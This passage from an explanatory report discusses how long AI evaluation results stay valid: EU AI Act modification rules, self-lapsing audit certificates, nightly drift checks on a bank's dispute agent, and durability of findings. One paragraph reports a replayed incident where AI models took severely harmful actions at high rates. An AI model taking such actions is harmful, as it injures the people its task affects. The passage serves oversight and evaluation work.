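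The European Union's AI Act similarly treats a system as new, and requires a new assessment, after a "substantial modification". *Article 3*, in the online copy of the law at artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the term to changes that the provider did not foresee or plan when it first assessed whether the system met the legal requirements. CERRE explains that the change must also either affect the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk AI or alter its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* lists a change of operating system or software architecture as one that may affect compliance.

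CERRE cites general EU product guidance that lets companies skip tests on anything a change doesn't affect, which is much the same idea as retesting by boundary. CERRE also suggests sorting changes into those that affect the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and the people responsible for oversight. Including the people is sensible, because a bank that removes its night reviewer has changed the system even if every program stays the same.

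The rules still leave a lot of room for argument. A provider that describes its future changes broadly in the first assessment will have fewer substantial modifications later. The EU's AI Office had not published its guidelines when CERRE wrote in June 2026, and the high-risk rules apply only from late 2027 or 2028.

The definition also works poorly when several systems depend on one another. In CERRE's hospital, the first vendor had declared its update in advance, so the update probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification. The other vendors changed nothing, so the risk to patients may have risen without any vendor having to reassess its system.

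The dispute agent may well fall outside the EU's high-risk category, which covers particular uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The companies would then have to define in their own contracts what counts as a material change, and can't leave this to the developers' retirement policies. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost. Anthropic advises them to test their applications well before the retirement date. Both suggestions are sensible, but they leave the testing to the customer, and comparing two models' answers wouldn't reveal that a queue sends claims twice.

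### Results that lapse automatically

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose certificates that stay valid only while certain conditions, such as the model version and safety configuration, remain the same. If one changes materially, the certificate would be downgraded or marked for review.

Auditors might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review new models and serious incidents as they arise, and monitor the model's live behaviour and settings continuously. Brundage and colleagues point to information security and aviation, where certified organisations must also keep meeting the requirements as they change. But AI systems may change far more often, and they acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger a new certification.

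The proposal concerns audits of developers, but the four companies could use it too. Their result might depend on the model's dated version, the queue's 60-second rule, the network's method of recognising duplicates, and who can pause the queue. If every change invalidated the result, it would stay valid for half a week on average. If only one change in ten affected these conditions, it would stay valid for about five weeks. Even that is short for an exercise that takes months to plan, so a change should normally lead to a partial retest rather than a new exercise.

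This still depends on someone reporting the change. To catch unreported changes, the bank could give the agent the same 100 practice disputes every night and compare the results, much as Moonshot compared the companies that host its model. If the agent suddenly passed many more cases to clerks, the bank would have good reason to call the developer.

Rare faults would take longer to detect. At 100 disputes a night, the bank would need more than 11 nights to collect the 1,140 runs needed to distinguish a 4% fault rate from a 2% rate. With 10,000 real disputes a day, over 2,000 additional customers would have encountered the fault by then. The nightly check is therefore good for catching large, sudden changes, but a planned change of model should go through all 1,140 runs before it reaches customers.

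### Which findings last longest?

Findings about organisations, such as a missing contact or unclear authority, should stay valid longer than measurements of a model's behaviour. Some evidence supports this. In Anthropic's replay of one of its 2026 incidents, two newer models took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Claude Mythos 5, so anyone who switched to one of them could no longer rely on Mythos 5's figure. Meanwhile, GridEx's reports keep recommending better emergency communications.

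Both examples are less clear than they look. The newer models' rate of roughly 30% is still alarming, so the same type of failure persisted even though the earlier number is out of date. The GridEx recommendation may have recurred for different reasons each time.

How long a result stays valid depends largely on whether the exercise found a fault or a success. If nobody on the bank's night desk has the developer's telephone number, that remains true until someone fixes it, but a finding that the desk has the right number can become false the day an engineer resigns. Suppose the contact list has eight names, and each person has a 15% chance of changing jobs within a year. The chance that at least one entry is wrong is then 28% after 13 weeks and 73% after a year.

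OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern. Warnings did not reach the right people for weeks, and the package server repair held for only about a day after testing resumed.

Faults in how systems fit together probably last an intermediate time. Replacing the model wouldn't stop the duplicate claims, because the queue sends the second copy. The duplicates would continue until one of the companies changed its rule, and they could return if someone changed it back.

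| Kind of finding | A fault lasts until | A good result lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Someone corrects the list | Someone on the list changes jobs |
| Authority to stop the agent | The companies change their rules | A reorganisation or a new contract |
| How the queue, agent and network fit together | One company changes the relevant rule | One company changes the relevant rule |
| How often the agent makes a particular mistake | The model or its instructions change, though a milder form may remain | The model, its instructions or the disputes change |
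| Staff's ability to respond | They practise | They forget, or new staff arrive |

The last row is partly a guess, but Skryabina and colleagues found little evidence that the improvements from health exercises lasted.

The after-action report could state when each finding needs review, instead of setting one date for the whole exercise. A monthly test call takes little effort and would keep the contact list current. The companies should test the suspend button again whenever someone changes the agent's software or the queue. A measured error rate should appear with the model's version and the date, and the bank should stop quoting it when the model or the mix of disputes changes.
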